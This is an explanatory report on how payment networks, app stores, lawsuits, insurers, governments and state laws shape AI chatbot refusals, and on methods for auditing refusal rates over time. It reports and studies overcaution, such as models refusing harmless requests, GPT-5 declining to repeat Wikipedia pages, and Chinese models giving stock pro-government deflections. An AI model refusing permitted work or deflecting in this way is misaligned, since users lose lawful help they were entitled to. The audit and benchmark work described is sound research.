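It can be hard to find out which payment company demanded a content restriction. In July 2025 the games store Steam banned content that might break the rules of payment processors and card networks, and removed many adult games. Mastercard denied that it had required any restrictions. Steam's owner, Valve, replied that processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage its brand. Both statements could be true, because a cautious processor can enforce a vague rule more strictly than the network that wrote it would. An AI image generator could refuse a request because of similar pressure, and the user might not know which company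 to ask about it.

In August 2025, 47 attorneys general urged payment companies to stop serving sellers of deepfake tools that make intimate images of people without consent. A coalition later complained, in a letter quoted by the privacy group EPIC, that leading technology and finance firms had disregarded formal requests. No card network is known to have cut off xAI over Grok, even though xAI was charging X users for access to its image tools during the scandal. Civitai, however, lost its payment processor over adult content that it considered legal. Payment companies, like app stores, may therefore be more willing to act against a small business than a large one.

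## Testing whether refusals changed

Few outsiders can compare a model's answers from before and after a lawsuit, contract or app store rule. The reporters who tested Grok's image limits in January had no earlier results to compare, and the before-and-after figures on self-harm from OpenAI were its own. Nobody knows in advance which of these demands will matter, so tests that researchers run on a schedule are the most useful.

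### Prompts, repeats and judges

A tester first needs a fixed set of prompts. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. Their system, AI Watchman, asks models every two weeks to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. Wikipedia changes constantly, so the researchers saved one version of each page. But repeating a page is an unusual request, and a model that won't repeat an article on abortion may still answer questions about abortion.

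Researchers test refusals with harmful prompts, to see whether a model refuses what it should, and with harmless ones, to see whether it refuses too much. Two early tests of over-refusal, XSTest (2023) and OR-Bench (2024), used harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Those questions are public, and developers have since had years to train on them. *AOR-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark for models that take spoken requests, found that Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless requests, and that changing a model's system prompt could noticeably change its refusal rate. In all such tests, the researchers decide what is harmless rather than applying the developer's rules.

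Models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get an answer one day and a refusal the next. GPT-4.1 answered in some rounds and refused in others on 5.6% of AI Watchman's pages, compared with no more than 0.2% for DeepSeek's model. A tester who asks each question only once before and once after a lawsuit may mistake this randomness for a change.

The tester also needs a rule for partial answers and a judge to apply it. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to apply their rule to 3,200 replies, after checking that its labels matched human labels in 95 of 100 cases.

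Different judges can still give different results. SpeechMap, an open project that tests whether models will write contentious political speech, replaced its judge, GPT-4o, with Grok-4.1-fast and rejudged the same 569,000 saved responses from 269 models. The overall share of requests that models fully completed changed only from 63.8% to 63.6%, but Claude Haiku 4.5's share fell from 27.1% to 20.8% and a small Microsoft model's rose from 53.7% to 64.3%. A tester who switched judges halfway through a study of Claude Haiku would have measured a drop of about six points even if the model had not changed. Testers can avoid this by saving every response and having one judge grade both halves.

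A count of refusals would miss cases where a model answers but doesn't do what was asked. According to The Future of Free Speech, researchers at Princeton asked models for social media posts opposing a viewpoint, and some models wrote posts supporting it 22% of the time.

### Which part of the product refuses

Most researchers test models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to a model without going through the chatbot app. Comparing the API with other versions of the same model can help to locate a refusal:

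| Comparison | Likely cause if refusal rates differ |
|---|---|
| App and API at the same time | The app's system prompt, filters or account settings, or a different model version |
| API with and without a system prompt | The system prompt |
| API with adjustable filters on and off | Those filters |
| The company's hosted model and the downloaded weights | A filter or hidden prompt on the company's servers |
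| An adult's account and a teenager's | Rules for that type of account |
| Two dated versions of the weights, run the same way | Training |

Wang, Baumann and colleagues made the first comparison for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026). They sent each prompt to the app and the API within seconds of each other, and repeated this five times. The API's answers were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate. Adding publicly circulated copies of the apps' system prompts to the API requests didn't reliably close the gap. The study measured accuracy, social bias and flattery but not refusals, where the gap could be larger or smaller. But the results show that a test of OpenAI's API can't establish what ChatGPT's users see.

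The form of a refusal is another clue to its source. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), Noels, Bied and colleagues treat error messages and identically worded denials as signs of a filter, and refusals with varied wording as signs of training. They analysed 156,486 responses about political figures from 14 models and found that 3.3% were refusals. They also ran Gemini with its adjustable filters off and again at the default setting, which isolates a filter's effect more directly.

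*Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 refused some requests containing lists of digits, returning no text and a code for a cybersecurity refusal. It refused 44% of requests when forty digits were separated by spaces, but none when the same digits were written without spaces. The expected answers were the same, so the refusals were probably triggered by the prompt, which suggests a filter. A re-check in November found no refusals.

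Downloaded weights give the clearest answer, because the user can run the model without going through a company's server. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its R1 model. Its official app has filters that interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive political topics, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). But *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that R1 also avoids such topics when people run it privately, so training must account for at least some of this behaviour. Saved weights also don't change, so a tester can test them again years later.

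A system prompt alone can have a large effect on how often a model refuses. SpeechMap found that xAI's grok-4-fast completed about 78% of its requests, far fewer than xAI's models usually did. xAI then changed the system prompt it adds to requests and asked SpeechMap to test again. The completion rate rose to 94% for the version that reasons before answering and 98% for the version that doesn't. This is unusually good evidence because SpeechMap tested before and after the change, and xAI itself named the cause. The pressure came from a volunteer project's published results, and xAI could respond without retraining anything.

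### A before-and-after comparison

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a court rules on 1 March that a developer is liable for wrong answers about medicine doses. A tester has been sending the model two kinds of harmless question. The ruling affects the questions about medicines. The questions about electrical repairs are controls, which also involve some danger but which the ruling doesn't cover. The tester uses 400 different prompts in each of the four groups:

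| Questions | Refused before | Refused after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 80 of 400 (20%) | 140 of 400 (35%) | +15 points |
| Electrical repairs | 40 of 400 (10%) | 56 of 400 (14%) | +4 points |

After the ruling, the model refused more requests of every kind, including the controls, whose refusal rate rose 4 points. If the rate for the other requests would have risen by the same amount without the ruling, the ruling accounts for 11 points of their 15-point rise. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences.

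The 11 points are an estimate, because another 400 prompts would have given slightly different rates. For a refusal rate p measured on n independent prompts, the variance is p(1 − p) ÷ n. The tester adds up the four variances and takes the square root to get the standard error:

√[(0.20 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.65 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.86) ÷ 400] ≈ 0.039

The 95% interval runs from about 3 to 19 points, which is 1.96 standard errors, or about 7.6 points, on either side of 11. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise, but the tester can't say whether the extra effect is small or very large.

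The formula assumes that the prompts are independent. Forty questions asked ten times each would also produce 400 answers, but a model tends to respond the same way each time it gets the same question, so the true interval would be wider than the formula gives.

The result also depends on how the tester adjusts for the controls. Subtracting 4 points assumes that, without the ruling, refusals of medicine and electrical questions would have risen by the same number of points. The tester could instead assume that they would have risen by the same proportion. Refusals of electrical questions rose by two fifths, from 10% to 14%. The same proportional rise would have taken refusals of medicine questions from 20% to 28%, leaving only 7 points to attribute to the ruling. A longer record from before March would help the tester choose between these assumptions.

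A bigger problem arises if the developer releases a new model in the same week. The controls would show if the new model were more cautious about everything, but the developer may have trained it to be careful about medicines in particular. The 11-point difference would then reflect that training, and the interval would be just as narrow.

If the API still offers the old model, the tester can send it the same prompts. If it also refuses more medicine questions than it did in February, new weights can't be the cause, so the developer has probably changed a filter or a hidden prompt. If the old model hasn't changed, the rise came with the new one, but the tester still doesn't know whether the ruling influenced its training. Testing a model from a rival that the ruling doesn't apply to would help, though the rival might have tightened its model too as a precaution.

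### Audits from 2025 and 2026

AI Watchman is the closest thing to a public record of refusals over time. In the summer of 2025, GPT-4.1 refused to repeat 3.9% of the Wikipedia pages tested and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, which fits OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 would refuse less. OpenAI's separate moderation filter flagged 2.4% of the pages. DeepSeek's model refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese.

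Dai and colleagues also found changes that OpenAI hadn't announced. In the week of 2 September 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate in the abortion category rose from 0% to 20%, and a few days later GPT-4.1's reached 30%. On 3 September the Texas legislature passed a bill letting private individuals sue people who distribute abortion medication. The timing makes the changes look like a reaction by OpenAI to legal risk.

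The 20% was only two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". To rule out chance, the researchers sent some pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time. It openly refused "Abortion" 88 times and failed to repeat the page the other 12 times. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated control page. The researchers concluded that refusals about abortion had probably increased.

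The reruns don't show that Texas was the reason. AI Watchman tracks 52 categories on five systems, and some of those 260 trend lines will jump by chance in a week when their subject is in the news. GPT-5's stated reason for the new refusals was that the pages contained "potentially dangerous procedural details", which sounds more like a safety rule than a response to the risk of lawsuits. But models' stated reasons are poor evidence. GPT-4.1 cited length for 70% of its refusals, yet it refused to repeat one long page on the persecution of Uyghurs and repeated more than 380 longer pages.

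In August, GPT-4.1's refusals on one Israel-related topic made a similar jump, from 20% to 60% in two weeks, while GPT-5 and the moderation filter showed no such rise. Comparing the systems rules out a change to the shared filter as the cause. But each topic has at most ten pages, so the jump came from no more than four pages.

Some of GPT-5's refusals do mention legal risk. The model refused to repeat Wikipedia's page on the "Weinstein effect", which lists people accused of sexual misconduct, because the allegations "could be defamatory". Dai and colleagues doubt that repeating Wikipedia creates much liability and compare such refusals to collateral censorship.

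Other studies compare one generation of models with the next. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) covered eight releases and found that newer GPT and Claude models refused much less than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested 16 smaller models by having them answer as people from different social groups. Needless refusals fell in later Llama and Qwen models but rose in Google's Gemma 2. Refusals therefore follow no single industry trend that researchers could subtract from a before-and-after result, and the trend for one company can depend on the test.

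Testers can also look for the influence of law by changing the country in a request. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions, did this in 2026 with ten models from six companies, The Next Web reports. *An Export We Don't Want*, the Board's report, found that the models refused 34% of requests for material criticising governments that restrict such speech, and 14% when the governments allow it. The Board says this may be "censorship-by-proxy", whether deliberate or not. A model may have learned the pattern from its training data without anyone at the company considering the foreign law.

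### China's refusal-rate standard

None of the American rules described so far says how often a model must refuse. China has a national standard that does. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It tells providers to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously invite illegal or unhealthy content, and to answer all others. An appendix sets out the test:

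| | Questions to refuse | Questions to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question bank | At least 500 | At least 500 |
| Subjects | 17 risks, including subversion, separatism, pornography and discrimination | China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as subjects such as gender and health |
| Sample | At least 300, drawn at random | At least 300, drawn at random |
| Expected refusal rate | At least 95% | At most 5% |

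People check the sampled answers by hand. The provider should update both question banks at least once a month. With 300 questions of each kind, a model can wrongly answer 15 and wrongly refuse 15 (5% of each kind) and still pass. Luck matters with a sample this small, so a model that would wrongly refuse 6% of the whole bank has a better than one in four chance of passing the wrongful-refusal half of the test.

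The percentages are less binding than they look, because the appendix is marked "for reference". The translators at Georgetown University question whether China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard. But regulators can use the standard when they assess a service, and Chinese law requires an assessment before the launch of any public chatbot that could shape opinion.

Unlike AIUC-1, the certification linked to insurance, the Chinese standard penalises over-refusal. But a low refusal rate doesn't mean that users get the information they asked for. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,000 political prompts that R1 avoided answering but American models handled normally. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of them. It gave the rest a stock answer favourable to the Chinese government, which a test that counts only refusals would pass. DeepSeek released R1 before the standard took effect, so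 the standard didn't cause this, but it does give developers a reason to prefer official answers to refusals.

### Chinese models and Chinese law

Chinese models refuse more questions about Chinese politics than American ones. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 such questions, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60%, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8%.

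Pan and Xu tested several explanations other than the law. The language of the question mattered much less than the model's origin, which suggests that Chinese training data isn't the whole cause. The gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models was also much smaller on less sensitive questions, which is evidence against Chinese models simply being weaker or more cautious. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study released before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. That fits a legal explanation, but ChatGLM is a single model with academic origins. Pan and Xu conclude that regulation may be an important factor but that their study doesn't prove it.

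The study can't measure the effect of the 2025 standard, because seven of the nine models date from 2023. A better test would compare versions of the same Chinese model from before and after 1 November 2025, with non-political questions as controls.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) controlled the wording more tightly in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86.1% of requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. The models refused requests for help organising people more often than requests for help expressing an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government.

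The four American models in the study also refused more often when requests were set in China (22.9%) than when they were set abroad (0%). Chinese rules can't easily explain this difference. American developers may worry about endangering users in China, or their models may have learned this caution from training data.

Liu and colleagues also compared political requests with harmful non-political ones, using the same method as the medicine example. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for political requests, but this comparison includes only eight models. Of the 70 ways to split those eight into two groups of four, 17 would give a difference at least that large. Adding prompts wouldn't make up for having so few models. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini reduced the estimate to −0.9 points.

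Counting refusals also understated the restrictions when the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese. In 23% of their political answers, the Chinese models deflected the request, for example by pointing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English.

The best evidence that the state changed a product is the internet regulator's own report on a campaign it ran from April to July 2025. In the report, which Pan and Xu quote, the regulator credits companies including 360 with getting better at blocking politically sensitive content. This connects a filter to a government demand more directly than any refusal rate does, though the regulator had reason to advertise its success and gave no test results.

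### Records that would allow firmer conclusions

Dated model versions would help most. Wang and colleagues could request one OpenAI model by a name that included its date, gpt-5.4-2026-03-05, but another was available only as gpt-5.3-chat-latest. A tester who uses the second name may get a different model next month without knowing it. Companies also retire old versions, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the earlier tests.

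A full history of system prompts would let testers run old system prompts on the same model and measure the effect of each edit. The history would have to include the instructions for tools such as web search, because those instructions contained the limits on quotation in Claude's leaked prompt.

For filters, the useful records are each new version's date and settings, and daily counts of requests checked and blocked in each category. Counts alone would protect users' privacy, but they can mislead because blocks also rise when more people ask dangerous questions. The developer could correct for that by running the same prompts through the old and new filters. Companies also have a legal reason to keep such logs private, as the music publishers' case against Anthropic showed.

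These records would show what changed and when. In the Texas case, a version history could show whether OpenAI changed either model in the first week of September 2025. Only an internal document, such as the request for the change or a lawyer's email about it, could show whether anyone there had the Texas bill in mind.

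## Which channels can be held to account

Testers can sometimes show that a model refuses more than it used to, but a person who has lost a useful answer also needs to know who wanted the refusal and where to complain. Six questions help to compare the channels:

- Is the demand public?
- Does the party making the demand give reasons?
- Does anyone disclose the resulting change?
- Can an affected user or company appeal?
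- Can an outsider verify compliance?
- Does anyone speak for users who lose lawful help?

The last question is easy to overlook because those who want a model to refuse often have lawyers, and users may not know they have lost an answer they would have wanted. When the music publishers and Anthropic agreed on Claude's lyric guardrails, no party to the case represented critics who want to quote one line of a song.

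| Channel | Public demand? | Reasons? | Change disclosed? | Appeal? | Outside check? | Who speaks for refused users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litigation | Usually, in the complaint | In rulings, rarely in settlements | Sometimes | The parties only | Partly, from court records | The defendant, if it wants to keep answering |
| Commercial contracts | Standard terms only | Sometimes | Sometimes, to customers | Some customers, to the vendor | Customers can check their own settings | Business customers that lose money |
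| Insurance | Exclusion forms, not underwriting questions | Rarely | No known case | Policyholders, over an unpaid claim | Private audits only | Nobody |
| Civilian procurement | Standard clauses, not every order | In general terms | To the agency | Contractors; others can comment on some drafts | The agency can test | Agencies for their own staff, and some advocacy groups |
| Military procurement | The policy, but few contract terms | Some in public, more through lawsuits | Rarely | Vendors, in court | The department only | The department, for its own staff |
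| App stores | Guidelines, not individual demands | To the developer | Sometimes, by the developer | Developers only | Anyone can test the app, but not against a private demand | The developer, if it objects |
| Payment networks | Some network rules, not processors' demands | Often vague | Sometimes, by the website | Depends on the processor's contract | Anyone can read the website's rules, but not the demand | The website, if it objects |

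Companies can appeal in most of these channels, but users almost never can. Apple's App Review Board, for example, considers appeals from developers but not from a user whose chatbot stopped writing love scenes after Apple rejected an update.

### Where the answer is only partly yes

Courts publish their reasons, and higher courts can correct them. Lawsuits also bring out documents that the public would not otherwise see, such as Anthropic's emails with the Pentagon. But a settlement can end all of this. The public can read the publishers' agreement with Anthropic because a judge made it a court order, whereas Character.AI settled with several families on undisclosed terms. The parties could keep the payment secret and still publish any term that changes what a model tells the public, but they have little reason to do so unless a judge or a law requires it.

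The public can see only part of how insurance influences what chatbots refuse. Anyone can read the exclusions that insurers file with state regulators, but not the private applications in which underwriters ask which subjects a chatbot discusses. If a business tightens its system prompt to get a lower premium, its customers may never learn about the question, the discount or the new prompt.

In civilian procurement, companies and advocacy groups could comment on GSA's drafts. But under the June draft, a contracting officer could have authorised changes to an individual order without public comment.

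Military contracts are the hardest to examine. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) calls the American approach "regulation by contract" because the government now uses agreements with individual vendors to settle questions it used to settle by law. Many of the Pentagon's AI deals appear to be "other transaction" agreements, which aren't covered by the main federal purchasing rules or by the law that gives ordinary contractors a dispute procedure. A vendor therefore has only the dispute procedure it negotiated. Even an ordinary contractor must usually keep working during a dispute and seek money later, after the government has used the model in the way the contractor objected to.

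OpenAI didn't say which kind of agreement it had signed. On 2 March 2026, after a public backlash, Altman posted an amendment on X under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. Public pressure got a military contract corrected within days, faster than most appeals are decided. But readers couldn't check how the contract defines surveillance, or whether "intentionally" allows a search that picks up Americans' messages by accident. Tillipman also asks which term would apply if OpenAI's filters blocked a use that "any lawful use" permits, which outsiders can't answer without the full text.

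### When government pressure becomes coercion

The First Amendment limits what the government can do to speech, but it doesn't stop Apple or Visa from setting their own rules. A government that can't ban a lawful chatbot might therefore pressure the chatbot's app store or payment processor instead. American courts have dealt with this tactic since long before chatbots, in cases about books and insurance.

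In 1956 Rhode Island created a commission to protect young people's morals. The commission couldn't ban books or prosecute anyone, but it sent a wholesale distributor, Max Silverstein & Sons, at least 35 notices about "objectionable" publications, including the novel *Peyton Place*. In these notices it usually reminded Silverstein that it could recommend prosecution, and it gave the police copies of its lists. An officer would then visit to ask what Silverstein had done. Silverstein stopped selling the titles and returned unsold copies, although the state later conceded that several weren't legally obscene.

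The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc., et al. v. Sullivan et al* (1963) held that this system was unconstitutional. Silverstein hadn't cooperated freely, because few people ignore officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The Court objected that publishers got no notice or hearing, that the commission never explained what made a book objectionable, and that no judge reviewed its decisions. Adults lost the books too, even though the commission was supposed to protect children. Officials may still talk privately with a distributor if their purpose is to help it obey the law.

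The Court also explained why it let the publishers sue when the notices had gone only to the distributor. A distributor that can't sell a few titles probably won't lose enough money to justify a lawsuit, while a publisher has invested in the book. A chatbot developer that earns a cent from an answer similarly has little reason to sue over losing it. But a user who loses one answer has far less at stake than a publisher, so official pressure on a chatbot could easily go unchallenged.

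The second case concerns insurers. Maria Vullo headed New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises insurers and banks. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, offered its members insurance that broke state law in some respects. In February 2018, according to the NRA, Vullo privately told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed, and Vullo later sent letters urging insurers and banks to consider whether dealing with such groups could harm their reputations.

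The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously sided with the NRA in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Vullo could criticise the NRA and enforce insurance law, but she couldn't use her power over insurers to punish the group's advocacy. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look at the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. No single factor is decisive. An offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute them. The illegality of the NRA's insurance didn't excuse Vullo.

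The Court noted that intermediaries often care less about a message than its speaker does, which is the central idea of collateral censorship. It added that voters are "an especially poor check" on threats made behind closed doors. Its examples include a sheriff who pressed credit card companies to stop serving Backpage, a website with adult advertisements. An official who privately threatened a card processor over an AI website's lawful images would be doing something very similar.

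The ruling helps plaintiffs less than it may seem to. The Court assumed the NRA's allegations were true because the case was at an early stage. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote separately that coercing a company isn't enough by itself, and that courts must still ask how the coercion violated someone's right to speak. The Court also left a lower court free to decide whether Vullo was immune from the claim. That court dismissed the suit in 2025, according to a report listed in the online encyclopedia entry *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

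These principles separate some of the demands on app stores. The three senators who asked Apple to remove Grok published their letter and couldn't prosecute Apple themselves, so their request looks like persuasion, though a lack of direct power doesn't rule out coercion. San Francisco's city attorney can enforce the law, but warning Apple about apps that undress people is probably legitimate if the aim is to stop illegal conduct. The Department of Homeland Security's pressure over apps for reporting immigration enforcement is more troubling if the apps were lawful, as the senators believed. A court would look at what officials told Apple and what Apple feared would happen if it refused.

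A claim about a chatbot would raise another difficulty, because neither *Bantam Books* nor the NRA ruling dealt with machine-written text. The publishers and the NRA had their own messages, but a chatbot composes its answer when a user asks. A developer might claim the answer as its own speech, or a user might claim a right to receive it.

### Why a government has more freedom as a buyer

Governments have more freedom when they buy a model for their own work. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in the NRA's case that a government may choose which views to express and doesn't have to be neutral about its own programmes. A state health department could therefore order a chatbot that recommends vaccination and declines to argue against it, but the state couldn't require every chatbot the public uses to do the same. The vendor can turn the contract down, and everyone else can still use the ordinary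 version.

A buyer is more clearly free to set terms for what it buys than for what the vendor sells to others. If the health department bought only from companies whose public chatbots also refused to criticise vaccines, it would be using its budget to restrict speech outside its own programme. A company would then have a much stronger argument that this was coercion.

It can be hard to tell a purchasing decision from a punishment. In the Anthropic rulings, Judge Lin saw retaliation for speech, while the D.C. Circuit saw a dispute over contract terms. On the D.C. Circuit's view, a vendor that won't remove a restriction may lose more than the contract, and the First Amendment offers it little help.

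### The case for and against private terms

Private terms can work quickly. Apple got xAI to change the Grok app by the end of January 2026, within a month of the surge in sexualised images. The Raine family's lawsuit was still undecided 15 months after they filed it. A company can also correct its own mistake quickly, as Anthropic did when it narrowed Fable 5's biology filter, while a legislature may need a year to amend a bad rule.

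Microsoft also has the advantage of expertise. It knows what its filter can detect and which settings customers need, so it could accept annotations for computer code but require blocking for ordinary text. A legislator would struggle to write a rule that detailed and keep it up to date as models change.

Supporters can also argue that people who can leave don't need a right of appeal. A bank that dislikes Microsoft's copyright conditions can give up the indemnity or buy a different model, and a vendor that dislikes the Pentagon's terms can decline the contract.

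Leaving is much harder for a small AI website that depends on card payments, or for a developer that wants to reach iPhone owners through an app. A few companies control these services, so one vague guideline can affect thousands of products. The argument that people can choose another service also assumes they know what they are choosing. A shopper who gets only half a birthday verse can't compare filters if the shop never mentions that it uses one.

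A contract usually gives the user no rights either. Microsoft and the greeting-card company in the earlier example both agreed to the filter and got something in return, but the shopper did neither. The card company has a reason to complain on the shopper's behalf if the refusal costs it sales, but it may not if the shopper gives up and buys a blank card.

The case for private terms is therefore fairly good for a large business choosing among several models, but weak for app stores and payment networks. Speed and expertise are reasons to let a company act before anyone has debated the rule, but not to let it keep the rule secret afterwards. Apple could have published a short account of what it required of Grok as soon as it approved the app.

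### Testing the proposed remedies

To compare the remedies, suppose a payment processor privately tells a developer that its chatbot must stop writing love scenes for adults. The scenes are lawful, but the developer can't afford to lose card payments, so it adds a filter.

**A change log for behaviour documents** would list each edit with its date. OpenAI already publishes dated versions of its Model Spec, so readers can find many edits, but they usually can't tell why OpenAI made them. A log could add those reasons. It would still miss the change in the love-scene case, because the developer changed a filter, not the document. To record that change and its cause, the log would also have to cover system prompts and filters, and the developer would have to write "required by a payment company" instead of "safety improvements". Civitai voluntarily gave its users roughly that explanation, but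 a payment processor's contract could forbid it, so the remedy might need a law that overrides such secrecy terms.

**Notice of guardrail changes** would reveal the new filter. GSA and the Energy Department already require contractors to report some of these changes, but only to the government. Users would have to be notified too. Each notice could give the date, the subject affected, and the refusal rate before and after the change.

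Developers adjust filters so often that a notice for every change would be useless. They could instead publish one when refusals of harmless requests rise or fall by five percentage points. Suppose a developer tests 400 independent prompts before a change and another 400 after it, and refusals rise from 10% to 15%. The margin of error on that difference is about 4.6 points, so the test could barely distinguish the rise from chance. Detecting a much smaller change would require more prompts.

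Giving notice also carries a risk, because an attacker can learn from a detailed announcement that a biology filter has been loosened and try again. That is a good reason to delay some notices about weapons or keep them vague, but not to hide a rule about love scenes or song lyrics.

**Transparency indices** score companies on what they disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers led by a Stanford group began in 2023, uses 100 indicators. Researchers can publish an index without any new law, and it can embarrass a company that discloses less than its rivals. But a developer can earn points for publishing a clear list of prohibited uses without revealing who asked for any of the prohibitions. An index would be more useful here if it also scored companies on whether they disclose outside demands and whether users can contest a refusal. The scores would still depend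 on the company's honesty unless the researchers also tested the product.

### What three state laws require about refusals

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, which they define as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. None of these laws requires a developer to publish how often its model refuses or why.

California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring developers to disclose what their models refuse. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses". A usage policy would probably satisfy this, so the developer wouldn't have to list what the model itself refuses. Terms negotiated with one customer aren't generally applicable, so they would stay private.

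The developer must also give people a way to contact it. The section doesn't require a reply, so this is not a right of appeal. In the love-scene case, a novelist could write to the developer and get no answer.

SB 53 has stricter rules for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they decide when a modified model needs a new report, and explain any material change to the framework within 30 days. All three states define catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through help with a biological weapon. Refusals about suicide, copyright and politics mostly fall outside that definition. Even a new biology filter may not require an explanation if the framework's wording stays the same.

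Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A similar rule could work for guardrail notices, because readers would at least learn that something was missing. Other information never reaches the public in full. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) explains that the law exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public records requests.

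New York copied California's disclosure list almost word for word. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Making a model refuse less on a military network would therefore probably not by itself require a new risk assessment. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, but the act gives users no right to sue.

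Businesses that only build on or host somebody else's model aren't covered either, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out. This leaves out the bank that limits its assistant to banking and the shop that adds a system prompt to please its insurer. New York's new AI office will supervise AI developers from within the Department of Financial Services, the agency that Vullo ran. The department also supervises insurers and banks, so the limits on officials' private threats could matter there again.

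Illinois goes further on verification by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. These are stronger safeguards than those in AIUC-1, the certification linked to insurance. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. An earlier version of California's bill would also have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

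The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer meets the law's framework requirements. If the framework relies on a filter to stop people from making biological weapons, the auditor may well examine how that filter works. But the law doesn't require a count of the students and doctors the filter turns away, so a developer that blocked every question about viruses could still pass.
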